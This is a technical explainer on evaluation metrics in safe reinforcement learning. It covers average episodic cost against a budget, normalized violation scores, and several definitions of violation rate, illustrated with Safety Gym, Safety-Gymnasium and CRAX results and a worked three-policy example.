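# How safe reinforcement learning is scored: cumulative cost, violation rates and the tradeoff with return

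## What a safe reinforcement learning experiment measures

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment, usually a simulation. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, in practice a neural network that turns an observation into a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, often a time limit, and the return is the sum of rewards over that episode. Training adjusts the policy over thousands of episodes to increase the return.

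In safe reinforcement learning, the environment returns a cost at each step, a nonnegative number that indicates harm or danger and is separate from the reward. The sum of these costs over an episode is the episodic cost, and the designer sets a limit on it, called the budget *d*. A good training method earns a high return while keeping the episodic cost within the budget. There are many ways to score how well a method stays within the budget, and they can give different results.

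Safe reinforcement learning grew out of a worry that learning by trial and error can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments that researchers still use, gives the example of a factory robot arm at the start of training. The arm has not yet learned how to assemble anything, so it may move at random and hit the people working nearby.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for harm from the reward can produce an unsafe agent. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that designers can't work out the right fine from the desired level of safety before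 training. If the fine is too small, the agent is unsafe, but one that is too large may stop it from learning anything. A fixed fine also doesn't limit harm during training, even if the final policy is careful. The three researchers propose that the designer choose the acceptable amount of harm and let the algorithm find the fine.

### The constrained problem

Written out, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

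$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\tau$ is one episode that it produces, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expectation: the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, given random starting states, randomness in the policy's own choices and randomness in how the environment responds. So $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected episodic cost, and the condition $J_C(\pi) \le d$ is the mean-cost constraint. The environment together with its cost and its budget makes up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.)

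The system's designer chooses the budget, *d*, which Ray and colleagues call a "human-selected hyperparameter"; their environments supply costs but no limit. Training cannot show that *d* was too generous, because an algorithm that uses the whole budget has still solved the problem as posed. Ray and colleagues justify having a limit by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This argument is easier to accept for minor speeding than for collisions with people, where the natural saturation point is zero.

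Lagrangian methods, one of two kinds of algorithm that recur in the results, turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. The policy maximizes $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the estimated average cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is under $d$. In the car example, $\lambda$ acts as the collision fine, which the algorithm now raises until the car meets the target. Researchers add the penalty to standard training algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and call the results PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

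The other is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Each update is restricted to policies close to the current one (the "trust region"). Among those whose predicted cost stays within *d*, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true expected cost after each such update can exceed *d* only by a bounded amount, which shrinks as the trust region shrinks, although the working algorithm solves the update only approximately.

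Achiam and colleagues discount costs in the constraint, so a cost at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the first step. Evaluations usually drop the discount. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes implementations that train on discounted targets and then score the resulting policies on plain sums. The algorithm therefore constrains a slightly different quantity during training from the one used to score it, and a method can exceed the budget for that reason alone.

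Researchers also choose whether to constrain the expected cost or some other quantity. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven common ways to write the constraint and describe the expected sum of costs as one of the most popular. They attribute this partly to convenience, since expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return and methods for estimating one also work for the other. The alternatives include limits on the probability of any unsafe state (chance constraints) and limits that must hold in every episode. Other researchers constrain the average cost over the worst episodes (tail constraints).

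### The usual test setting

Many published numbers come from one family of simulated tasks. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box, and it incurs cost for entering hazard zones, knocking into fragile vases, or touching pillars and moving obstacles. The layout changes at random with every episode, so memorizing a route does not help. Episodes last 1,000 steps, an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe step costs 0, and *d* is 25, so a policy meets the constraint if it averages no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor after a software component that the original depended on lost support. It added robots and tasks, including running robots with a speed limit, and was tested with the same budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming still use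 1,000-step episodes and *d* = 25 on all their tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same budget in a similar benchmark that runs on graphics processors, up to 200 times faster than comparable older ones.

### What the cost counts

The 0-or-1 cost shows whether something unsafe happened at a step, but not how bad it was. It reflects severity only through duration, since each unsafe step adds 1. A robot at the rim of a hazard zone incurs the same cost per step as one in the middle, and touching a pillar gently for one step costs 1, the same as hitting it at full speed for one step.

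Graded costs also reflect how severe a violation is. In Tomilin and colleagues' hazard zones, the cost grows with the depth of penetration, and in one of their tasks it grows with the agent's height above a threshold. They still use simple indicators for speeding, leaving the permitted area and putting a restricted limb on the ground. With graded costs, an episodic cost of 25 could come from a few deep intrusions or many shallow ones, not necessarily from 25 unsafe steps.

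Indicator costs also differ in how they count simultaneous violations. Ray and colleagues use one indicator for all kinds of violation, so a step has a cost of 1 whether the robot touches one forbidden object or two. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, as Tetteh and Fleming describe them, the step cost is the sum of separate violation indicators, so a robot that stands in a hazard zone while a moving obstacle hits it can incur a cost of 2. When violations overlap, a budget of 25 is therefore somewhat stricter than under Ray and colleagues' scoring. Two papers can both report a cost of 30 against a limit of 25 and describe slightly different amounts of unsafe behavior.

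The cost leaves out some harms. The first constrained level of Safety Gym's Goal task has one vase on the floor, and hitting it adds no cost. The same is true of a pillar in the first constrained level of the Push task. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation keeps the exemption for the vase. A policy could therefore hit the vase in every episode and still finish with an episodic cost of 0, and no statistic computed from the costs would show the collisions.

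This design decision is harmless in a benchmark but a serious limit elsewhere, because somebody has to write the cost function, and people leave things out. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, a 2024 paper on learning costs from feedback instead of writing them by hand, gives the example of driving, where it is very hard to design a cost function that covers every unsafe behavior, including aggressive lane changes. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that costs can be wrong, but reply that human data can train a cost function just as it can train a reward function, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets would. They may well be right about how to obtain good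 cost functions, but anyone reading a results table still has to take the cost function as given.

### From a table of costs to a few numbers

The data from an experiment is essentially a very long table. Each row records the cost of one step, the episode it belongs to, when in training that episode took place, and the seed. A seed is one independent training run of the same algorithm with different random numbers, which affect things like the network's initial weights, the layouts and the actions the agent tries. Different seeds can produce quite different policies, so researchers report results over several seeds.

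Part of the table comes from training and part from evaluation. During training, the policy keeps changing and the agent chooses actions partly at random, so the costs come from many different policies, including the poor early ones. In a separate evaluation, the researchers freeze a policy and run it for new episodes. Tetteh and Fleming take the final policy of each run, switch off the randomness in its actions and run it for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. Tomilin and colleagues train with ten seeds and average over 128 episodes. Ji and colleagues used 3 seeds and 10 evaluation iterations when comparing their code with older implementations.

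Where the agent trains determines which part of the table matters more. Costs during training harm nobody in a simulator, but on real hardware they are real collisions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires $J_C(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ in every episode $n$ of learning, as well as for the final policy.

A safe reinforcement learning experiment can compress billions of measurements into a few numbers. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots (a simple sliding robot and a wheeled one) for 10 million steps per run and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million. Across five algorithms, eighteen environments and three seeds, that comes to nearly eleven billion steps, each with its own cost. Their overall summary has fifteen numbers, three per algorithm, one of which measures return.

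Every measure of safety is a way of doing this compression. It may add up the costs within each episode or count the episodes with any cost. It may average over episodes or take the worst one, and it may cover all of training or only the end. The reader cannot recover the original values from the summary. If two policies have different rows but the same summary, they are equally safe by that measure.

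### Three policies as raw data

An invented example lets us apply the measures to the same data. Suppose a researcher evaluates three trained policies for 100 episodes each in the usual setting: 1,000 steps per episode, a cost of 1 per unsafe step, and a budget of *d* = 25.

| Policy | Number of episodes | Cost in each episode | Return in each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 95 | 0 | 18 |
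| B | 5 | 300 | 18 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 20 |

Policy A might clip the edges of hazard zones on its way to the goals, spending 20 steps inside them in every episode. Policy B avoids the hazards in 95 layouts but spends 300 of the 1,000 steps inside them in the other 5, perhaps because a certain arrangement of obstacles traps it there. Policy C also clips the edges, for 30 steps in every episode, and reaches more goals than A.

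These rows record totals per episode rather than individual steps, so A's 20 unsafe steps could be one long stretch or twenty separate incidents. The rows also cover only evaluation episodes, so they omit the cost incurred while training each policy. Each policy comes from a single seed.

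## Average cost per episode against a budget

The standard safety measure is an estimate of the expected episodic cost $J_C(\pi)$. After training, the researcher runs the final policy for $N$ episodes, adds up the costs in each episode without discounting, and averages the $N$ sums:

$$\hat J_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1} c_{i,t}.$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of episode $i$, and $T_i$ is the number of steps in that episode. The policy passes if $\hat J_C \le d$. With several seeds, researchers compute $\hat J_C$ for each seed's final policy and average the results, usually adding a standard deviation or a confidence interval to show how much the seeds differ.

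In the example with three policies, A has an average cost of 20 per episode, B averages (95 × 0 + 5 × 300) / 100 = 15, and C averages 30. With *d* = 25, A and B pass and C fails. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the constraint below every policy that satisfies it, so C ranks last despite its higher return. B ranks first, with a higher return than A (18 to 15) and a lower cost, even though it spends 300 steps in hazard zones in one layout out of twenty.

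Researchers have good reasons to use the average anyway. It matches the problem that they gave the algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO try to keep expected episodic cost within *d*, and the average over fresh episodes is a direct check on whether they managed it. The safety guarantee that Vignola and colleagues prove for their method also concerns expected cost. The average is cheap, too, because every episode adds information, whereas a measure of rare disasters learns little from the ordinary ones. (How many episodes are enough is a separate question, and for a policy like B the answer is a lot.)

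Measuring average cost per episode against a budget lets researchers compare results across papers, at least when the tasks match. Tomilin and colleagues tested this by using PPO-Lagrangian to train a four-legged robot to run under a speed limit in both their own benchmark, CRAX, and Safety-Gymnasium. They used ten seeds, 2 million steps and a budget of 25 in each. In both, return reached nearly 3,000 and cost hovered around 25, even though the two simulators handle contact between objects differently. For a fair comparison, they had to fix the episode length in CRAX at 1,000 steps and switch off its reward scaling. They warn that scores on CRAX's navigation tasks, which they made harder than the originals, are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium numbers.

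### What a budget of 25 permits

If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps on average. A policy can reach that budget by taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or by being unsafe for the whole of one episode in forty and safe in the rest.

The 2.5% figure assumes that overlapping violations count only once. If the environment adds them up and a robot always commits two kinds of violation at once, each unsafe step has a cost of 2, so a budget of 25 permits an average of 12.5 unsafe steps per episode, or 1.25% of steps. If up to *k* violations can add up in one step, an average cost of exactly 25 shows only that the policy is unsafe for between 2.5%/*k* and 2.5% of its steps.

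A fixed budget is also stricter per step when episodes are longer. Tomilin and colleagues apply the same budget of 25 to episodes of very different lengths. A robot arm that reaches for targets has 200 steps per episode, so it may incur an average cost of 0.125 per step. A humanoid that runs under a speed limit has 2,000 steps, so it may incur 0.0125 per step. Two policies that average a cost of 24 per episode on these tasks are equally within budget, but the arm incurs ten times as much cost per step as the humanoid.

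Indicator costs leave severity out of the average, and graded costs only partly fix this. Vignola and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tires, and set the cost to the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash that stops the car has four times the cost at twice the speed. Harder crashes therefore raise the average more, but one still counts the same as four crashes at half the speed. If the hard crash destroys the car and the gentler ones only scratch it, this weighting is wrong, and the designer needs a cost that rises more steeply with speed.

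### The CRAX protocol

CRAX is a good example of how researchers apply the measure in 2026, because Tomilin and colleagues document the procedure in detail. They chose eight tasks:

- A simple rolling robot drives to goals, circles a point, or pushes a block into a goal (Point Goal, Point Circle and Point Push).
- A humanoid runs under a speed limit or walks under a low ceiling (Humanoid Velocity and Humanoid Height).
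- A six-legged robot walks with some feet off the ground (Spider Lift).
- A two-legged robot walks along a path with hazard zones (Walker Pathway).
- A robot arm reaches for targets among hazards (Reacher Reach).

Each task has three levels of difficulty, which mostly differ in one parameter. For instance, the ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.15 to 1.00 meters, and the spider has to keep two, then three, then four feet up.

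They trained seven cost-aware algorithms and plain PPO, which ignores cost, for 500 million steps per run, using ten seeds. They averaged the final policy's undiscounted return and cost over 128 evaluation episodes and called the policy safe if its cost was below 25. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, they counted how often each algorithm was safe and how often it won by having the highest return of any safe algorithm. The whole suite takes two weeks on a single graphics processor.

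The main text of Tomilin and colleagues' paper describes separate evaluation episodes, but the appendix on settings describes the reported rewards and costs as sums from training episodes, logged every million steps. The difference could matter because the agent picks its actions partly at random during training. The constraint as written must also hold from every starting state, while the evaluation averages over starting states. If the same few layouts trap policy B every time, B breaks the constraint but still passes the evaluation comfortably.

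### Discounting and early endings

Many algorithms constrain the discounted cost, while the results table reports the plain sum, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a policy incurs a constant cost of $c$ per step. Over a 1,000-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost is about $c/(1-\gamma) = 100c$, and its undiscounted cost is $1000c$. If the policy exactly meets a limit of 25 on the discounted cost, then $c = 0.25$ and its undiscounted cost is 250, ten times the budget.

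The gap is even wider when the unsafe steps come late. With the same discount, 25 unsafe steps at the end of an episode have a discounted cost of only about 0.001.

Researchers can rescale the limit in more than one way to deal with the constant-rate problem. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the budget into a per-step threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$. Tomilin and colleagues use $d/T$, where $T$ is the episode length, when they adjust their penalties. For 1,000-step episodes, the two thresholds agree only if $\gamma = 0.999$. With $d = 25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first is 0.25 and the second is 0.025. A paper that gives only $d = 25$, without specifying whether the algorithm constrained discounted or undiscounted cost, omits a detail that could decide whether the method passes.

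Another problem is that an unsafe robot can stay within the budget because its episode ends early. Suppose a walking robot is unsafe for 10% of its steps. Over 1,000 steps, it would collect a cost of 100 and exceed the budget. If it falls and the episode ends at step 200, it collects only 20 and stays within it. In CRAX, an episode ends when a robot that can lose its balance leaves a healthy range of heights or angles. Only the Walker Pathway task adds a cost for falling.

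A low cost can be misleading, as results on the hardest level of Spider Lift show. Five of the eight algorithms finished there with returns of 0.0 or 0.1 and costs between 1.1 and 1.6, while unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.6. All five count as safe, and the one with a return of 0.1 wins the level. The robots may have fallen at once or barely moved, but either way they had not learned to walk safely. Readers could tell which happened if Tomilin and colleagues had listed the average episode length next to the average cost.

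### Close calls and mixed seeds

A Lagrangian method relaxes its penalty whenever cost is below *d*. If unsafe behavior earns reward, a well-tuned run should therefore end with a cost very close to *d*, and whether the policy passes then depends on small errors.

On the first level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy while bounding its expected cost, had a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1. PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe and ranks first on the level, while FOCOPS counts as unsafe. A separate experiment used the same task and settings but three seeds and 300 million steps. FOCOPS had an average cost of 24.8 in that experiment and would have counted as safe.

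Rounding can hide whether a method stayed within budget. On the third level of Reacher Reach, CRPO, which alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost, had a return of 140.0 at a printed cost of 25.0. FOCOPS had a return of 125.4 at a cost of 24.2. The totals in the summary add up only if CRPO was counted as over budget and FOCOPS as the winner.

The summary percentages have the same problem, because they count an excess of 0.2 and an excess of more than 1,200 equally as failures. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations, and its only failure was a cost of 25.3. P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the policy exceeds the budget, failed in seven, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0. Unconstrained PPO failed in 21, with costs as high as 1,244.7. Ray and colleagues were more lenient and accepted an average violation within noise of zero. That seems more sensible,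 though it requires an estimate of the noise.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a failed run. For example, if the budget is 25 and five seeds have costs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 80, the average is 24 and the algorithm passes, even though one of the runs produced a policy at more than three times the budget. Someone who trains the algorithm once and deploys the result could get a policy like that one.

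Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives it alongside the ordinary average cost at the end of training, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons* uses it for both reward and cost. This is a reasonable way to keep one lucky or unlucky run from dominating the return, but for cost it discards the results that a safety evaluation most needs. In the example with five seeds, the interquartile mean is 10. Listing the cost for each seed avoids this problem and takes very little space.

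### Scaling by an unconstrained algorithm

Raw costs are hard to average across tasks, because some tasks are much more dangerous than others. Ray and colleagues therefore compare each policy's excess cost with the excess of an algorithm that ignores cost. Their normalized violation is

$$\bar M_C = \frac{\max(0,\ J_C - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\ J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6},$$

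where $J_C^{\text{PPO}}$ is the average episodic cost of unconstrained PPO in the same environment, taken over the last five rounds of training to reduce noise. If PPO has a cost of 60 and the policy has a cost of 32, then with *d* = 25 the score is 7/35 = 0.2. The policy still has a fifth of the excess that PPO had. A score of 0 means that the policy is within budget, and a score above 1 means that it is worse than an agent that never looked at the cost.

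Ray and colleagues compute the score for each training run before averaging. Because the score never goes below zero, a very safe run can't offset an unsafe one. In the example where the runs cost 10, 10, 10, 10 and 80 and PPO costs 60, the average score is 0.31, even though the average cost of 24 is under budget.

Averaging over environments can still hide large differences between robots. CPO's score across all eighteen environments was 0.593, which suggests that it removes about 40% of the excess cost. But it removed nearly two thirds of the excess with the easy robots, Point (0.353) and Car (0.361), and none with the hard one, the four-legged Doggo (1.065). The two Lagrangian methods had overall scores of 0.026 and 0.018.

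Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, a benchmark with 72 predefined test suites, use a simpler ratio:

$$\text{normalized cost} = \frac{J_C}{J_C^{\text{TRPO}}}.$$

The ratio uses unconstrained TRPO as its reference and leaves out the budget. This makes sense for these experiments, where the target cost is zero for every safe algorithm and any reduction in cost counts as progress. If a designer has a nonzero budget, the ratio can't show whether a policy meets it.

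The following table applies both formulas to the worked example and to three results from CRAX, with PPO as the reference throughout.

| Case | Policy cost | Unconstrained cost | Normalized violation | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 32 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| P3O, Point Circle, level 1 | 29.0 | 45.0 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| CRPO, Humanoid Velocity, level 1 | 29.0 | 1,153.0 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
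| PPO-Lagrangian, Humanoid Height, level 1 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 0 | 0.32 |

P3O and CRPO both exceed the budget by 4.0, but P3O's normalized violation is more than fifty times as large. The difference comes entirely from how much cost PPO incurred on each task. The cost ratio has the same weakness. It also ranks CRPO's over-budget policy far ahead of PPO-Lagrangian's policy on Humanoid Height, even though the latter incurs less than a third of the permitted cost.

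The last row also shows a problem with the first formula. PPO is within budget on that task, so the denominator falls back to $\varepsilon$, and a policy with a cost of 26 would have a normalized violation of one million. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained agents partly to show that their environments weren't safe by default, so the formula suits those environments, but it needs checking before use on a new benchmark.

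A changing reference can also distort comparisons between levels of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues compared a task with eight static hazards to a version in which the hazards move toward the robot. TRPO's raw cost rose significantly on the harder version. Based on the normalized scores, they report that most of the safe algorithms behaved more safely there and conclude that these algorithms are resilient to harder constraints. This may be right, but the ratio of a policy's cost to TRPO's can fall even when the policy's cost rises. If a policy's cost rises from 10 to 20 while TRPO's rises from 20 to 50, the policy's score improves from 0.5 to 0.4 even though its cost has doubled.

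Zhao and colleagues also normalize reward, capping the ratio at 1, so an algorithm gets no extra credit for earning more than TRPO. When some ratios are negative, they shift all the ratios upward based on the lowest one in the experiment. Adding one very poor algorithm to the comparison could therefore change the scores of all the others.

### How other recent papers report average cost

As Tetteh and Fleming complain, papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep average episodic cost as the main safety number, but they estimate it in different ways. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the usual 1,000-step episodes and budget of 25. It plots training curves from the episodes the agent learns from, and separately evaluates the policy over 20 episodes without randomness in its actions. To compare methods late in training, it averages the last ten logged training points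 of each run. *SB-TRPO* (2025) averages cost over the past 50 training episodes and over five seeds. Averages like these can mix several versions of the policy, so they describe the end of training more than they describe any one deployable policy.

Offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset instead of by trial and error, usually divide the average cost by the limit, so a policy is safe if the result is at most 1. Some offline papers average this ratio over several limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calculates the ratio from three training runs with 20 evaluation episodes each, using a limit of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on two other sets of tasks. A score of 1 on Safety-Gymnasium therefore means an average cost of 10, compared with 25 under the usual online budget. The method uses information about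 whether individual states are safe, but the paper follows the standard protocol to allow comparison and notes that its results therefore concern average cost, not the safety of individual states.

*EpiFlow* (2026), another offline method, averages over 500 evaluation episodes and five seeds. It highlights the method with the lowest cost on each task and uses reward only to break ties, so a policy with a cost of 1 beats one with a cost of 2 whatever their returns. Under the rule of Ray and colleagues, both policies are within budget and the one with the higher return could win.

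*SB-TRPO* sets the cost limit to zero for all the methods it compares against, as Zhao and colleagues do. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the average, because safe episodes can no longer offset unsafe ones. Costs are never negative, so the expected cost can be zero only if the policy has no chance of incurring any. Policies A, B and C would all fail this test, but so would almost all others. Zhao and colleagues found that CPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero violations even with a target of zero. When every method fails, researchers have to go back to comparing average costs, or count how often each policy is unsafe.

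## Violation rates per step and per episode

A violation rate is the percentage of steps or episodes in which something unsafe happens. Average cost instead measures how much unsafe behavior a policy produces. Papers use the term "violation rate" for at least four different quantities, so a rate means little without its definition. For example, Policy A from the worked example has a violation rate of 2%, 100% or 0%, depending on the definition.

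### Four definitions

The **share of unsafe steps** divides the number of unsafe steps by the number of all steps:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1} \mathbb{1}[c_{i,t} > 0]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the share of unsafe steps twice, once for test episodes and once for all of training. The paper calls both numbers cost rates because each is the total cost divided by the number of steps. All costs in the paper are 0 or 1, so the cost rate equals the share of unsafe steps. The two differ if costs are graded or if simultaneous violations add up.

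The **episode violation rate** is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_t c_{i,t} > 0\Big].$$

Control theorists often limit this quantity, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues lists such a limit as a common way to write a safety constraint.

The **over-budget rate** is the share of episodes whose episodic cost $C_i$ exceeds the budget:

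$$\hat o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[C_i > d].$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, list a violation rate of this kind for their final policies. Their main safety measure is the **training over-budget rate**, which applies the same formula to the $M$ episodes that the agent goes through while it learns:

$$\hat o_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[C_j > d].$$

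The result describes a training run, not any one policy.

A variant of the training rate is the share of epochs whose average cost exceeds *d*, where an epoch is the batch of episodes between two policy updates. If every epoch had 19 episodes that cost 0 and one that cost 300, the same mix as policy B, 5% of episodes would be over budget but 0% of epochs would be.

The evaluation episodes of policies A, B and C give the following values, with *d* = 25.

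| Policy | Share of unsafe steps | Episode violation rate | Over-budget rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1.5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 3% | 100% | 100% |

B is the safest policy by the share of unsafe steps and by the episode violation rate, while A is the safest by the over-budget rate. A and C have the same episode violation rate, although C goes over budget in every episode and A never does.

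### From steps to episodes

When every episode has $T$ steps and costs are 0 or 1, the share of unsafe steps is the average cost divided by $T$, so it adds no information. It becomes useful when episodes end early. For example, the walking robot that stays within budget by falling over is still unsafe in 10% of its steps.

When episodes differ in length, the per-step violation rate also depends on whether researchers pool all the steps or average the rates of individual episodes. For example, suppose one episode has 100 steps, 50 of them unsafe, and another has 1,000 steps, all safe. The pooled rate is 50/1,100, or 4.5%, while the average of the two episodes' rates, 50% and 0%, is 25%.

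The share of unsafe steps says little about how many episodes contain a violation. Let $n$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode, and $v$ the probability that there is at least one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[n] = v \cdot \mathbb{E}[n \mid n \ge 1].$$

For policy B, this is 15 = 0.05 × 300. An episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step and at most $T$, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n]}{T} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[n].$$

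The upper bound is also a case of Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. It is useful only if the expected number of unsafe steps is below 1. For a policy that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode, the bound is 25, which adds no information because a probability can never exceed 1.

Between these limits, everything depends on how the unsafe steps cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 steps is unsafe with probability $p = 0.001$, independently of the others. The expected number of unsafe steps is 1, and the chance of at least one is

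$$1 - (1-p)^T = 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If the unsafe steps instead come in blocks of 50, an average of one unsafe step per episode means one block every 50 episodes, so about 2% of episodes contain a violation. If each episode has exactly one unsafe step, all of them do. The average cost is 1 in all three cases.

Even when very few steps are unsafe, many episodes can contain a violation. If steps are independent and episodes last 1,000 steps, keeping 99% of episodes free of violations requires a per-step violation rate $p$ of about 0.00001, or one unsafe step in 100,000. Real violations are rarely independent, since a robot inside a hazard zone at one step is probably still there at the next. This clustering makes the episode violation rate lower than it would be for independent steps with the same $p$, but a researcher has to count the episodes with violations to find out how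 much lower.

An algorithm can also estimate the chance of a violation directly as it learns. Recovery RL, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested, trains a network to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Once a step is unsafe, the factor $(1 - c_t)$ is zero and later violations add nothing. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the value is exactly the probability of at least one unsafe step from now on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain violation 100 steps away counts as only 0.37. When the value for the action that the agent wants to take exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes control.

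### What a limit on the mean guarantees about single episodes

Markov's inequality gives the most that anyone can conclude about single episodes from the average cost alone. An episode that costs at least $a$ contributes at least $a$ to the sum, so

$$P(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

If the average cost per episode is 25, at most 10% of episodes can cost 250 or more, but all of them could cost 25 or more. To guarantee that at most 5% of episodes reach a cost of 25, the designer would have to limit the average to 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, a twentieth of the usual budget.

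A policy can come very close to this bound. If 25 of every 26 episodes cost 26 and the other costs 0, the average is exactly 25. The policy satisfies the mean-cost constraint but exceeds the budget in 96% of its episodes.

The over-budget rate is no better as a guide to the mean cost. If the budget is 25, a policy could have a cost of 25 in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 5%. Its over-budget rate would be only 5%, but its mean cost would be 73.75, nearly three times the budget.

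These cases are extreme, but Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide real examples in their comparison of ways to adjust the penalty weight $\lambda$ in Lagrangian methods. The classical rule adds up past excesses, so it reacts late and the cost swings above and below the budget. The PID rule, named after the proportional-integral-derivative controller that is standard in industry, also responds to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. Their own rule, which draws on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates disturbances to the cost, compensates for them, and gradually tightens the target toward the budget. They report the following results for final policies of a swimming robot under a speed limit.

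| Training algorithm | Rule for $\lambda$ | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | PID | 22.44 | 28.02% |
| PPO | ADRC | 16.77 | 14.16% |
| TRPO | PID | 21.34 | 37.85% |
| TRPO | ADRC | 19.03 | 12.16% |

All four policies meet a mean-cost constraint of 25, the budget that the paper's other results imply. The policies that use the PID rule still exceed that limit in more than a quarter of episodes. Under either rule, the policy with the lower average cost has the higher violation rate.

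During training, a method that holds the average cost right at the budget may exceed the budget in about half of its episodes. On a task in which a model race car circles a point, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained DDPG, an algorithm that reuses old experience, with the classical Lagrangian rule. Over all of training, its average cost was 25.03, almost exactly the budget, and 50.5% of its episodes were over budget. The mean-cost constraint limits only the average, so a designer who wants few episodes over budget needs a different constraint.

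### Constraints that limit a rate

Designers can limit a violation rate directly instead of limiting the mean. A chance constraint sets a maximum probability for an unsafe outcome. A *joint* chance constraint covers all steps of an episode together, so it limits the episode violation rate. An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability 1 and can apply to the episodic cost or to each step separately.

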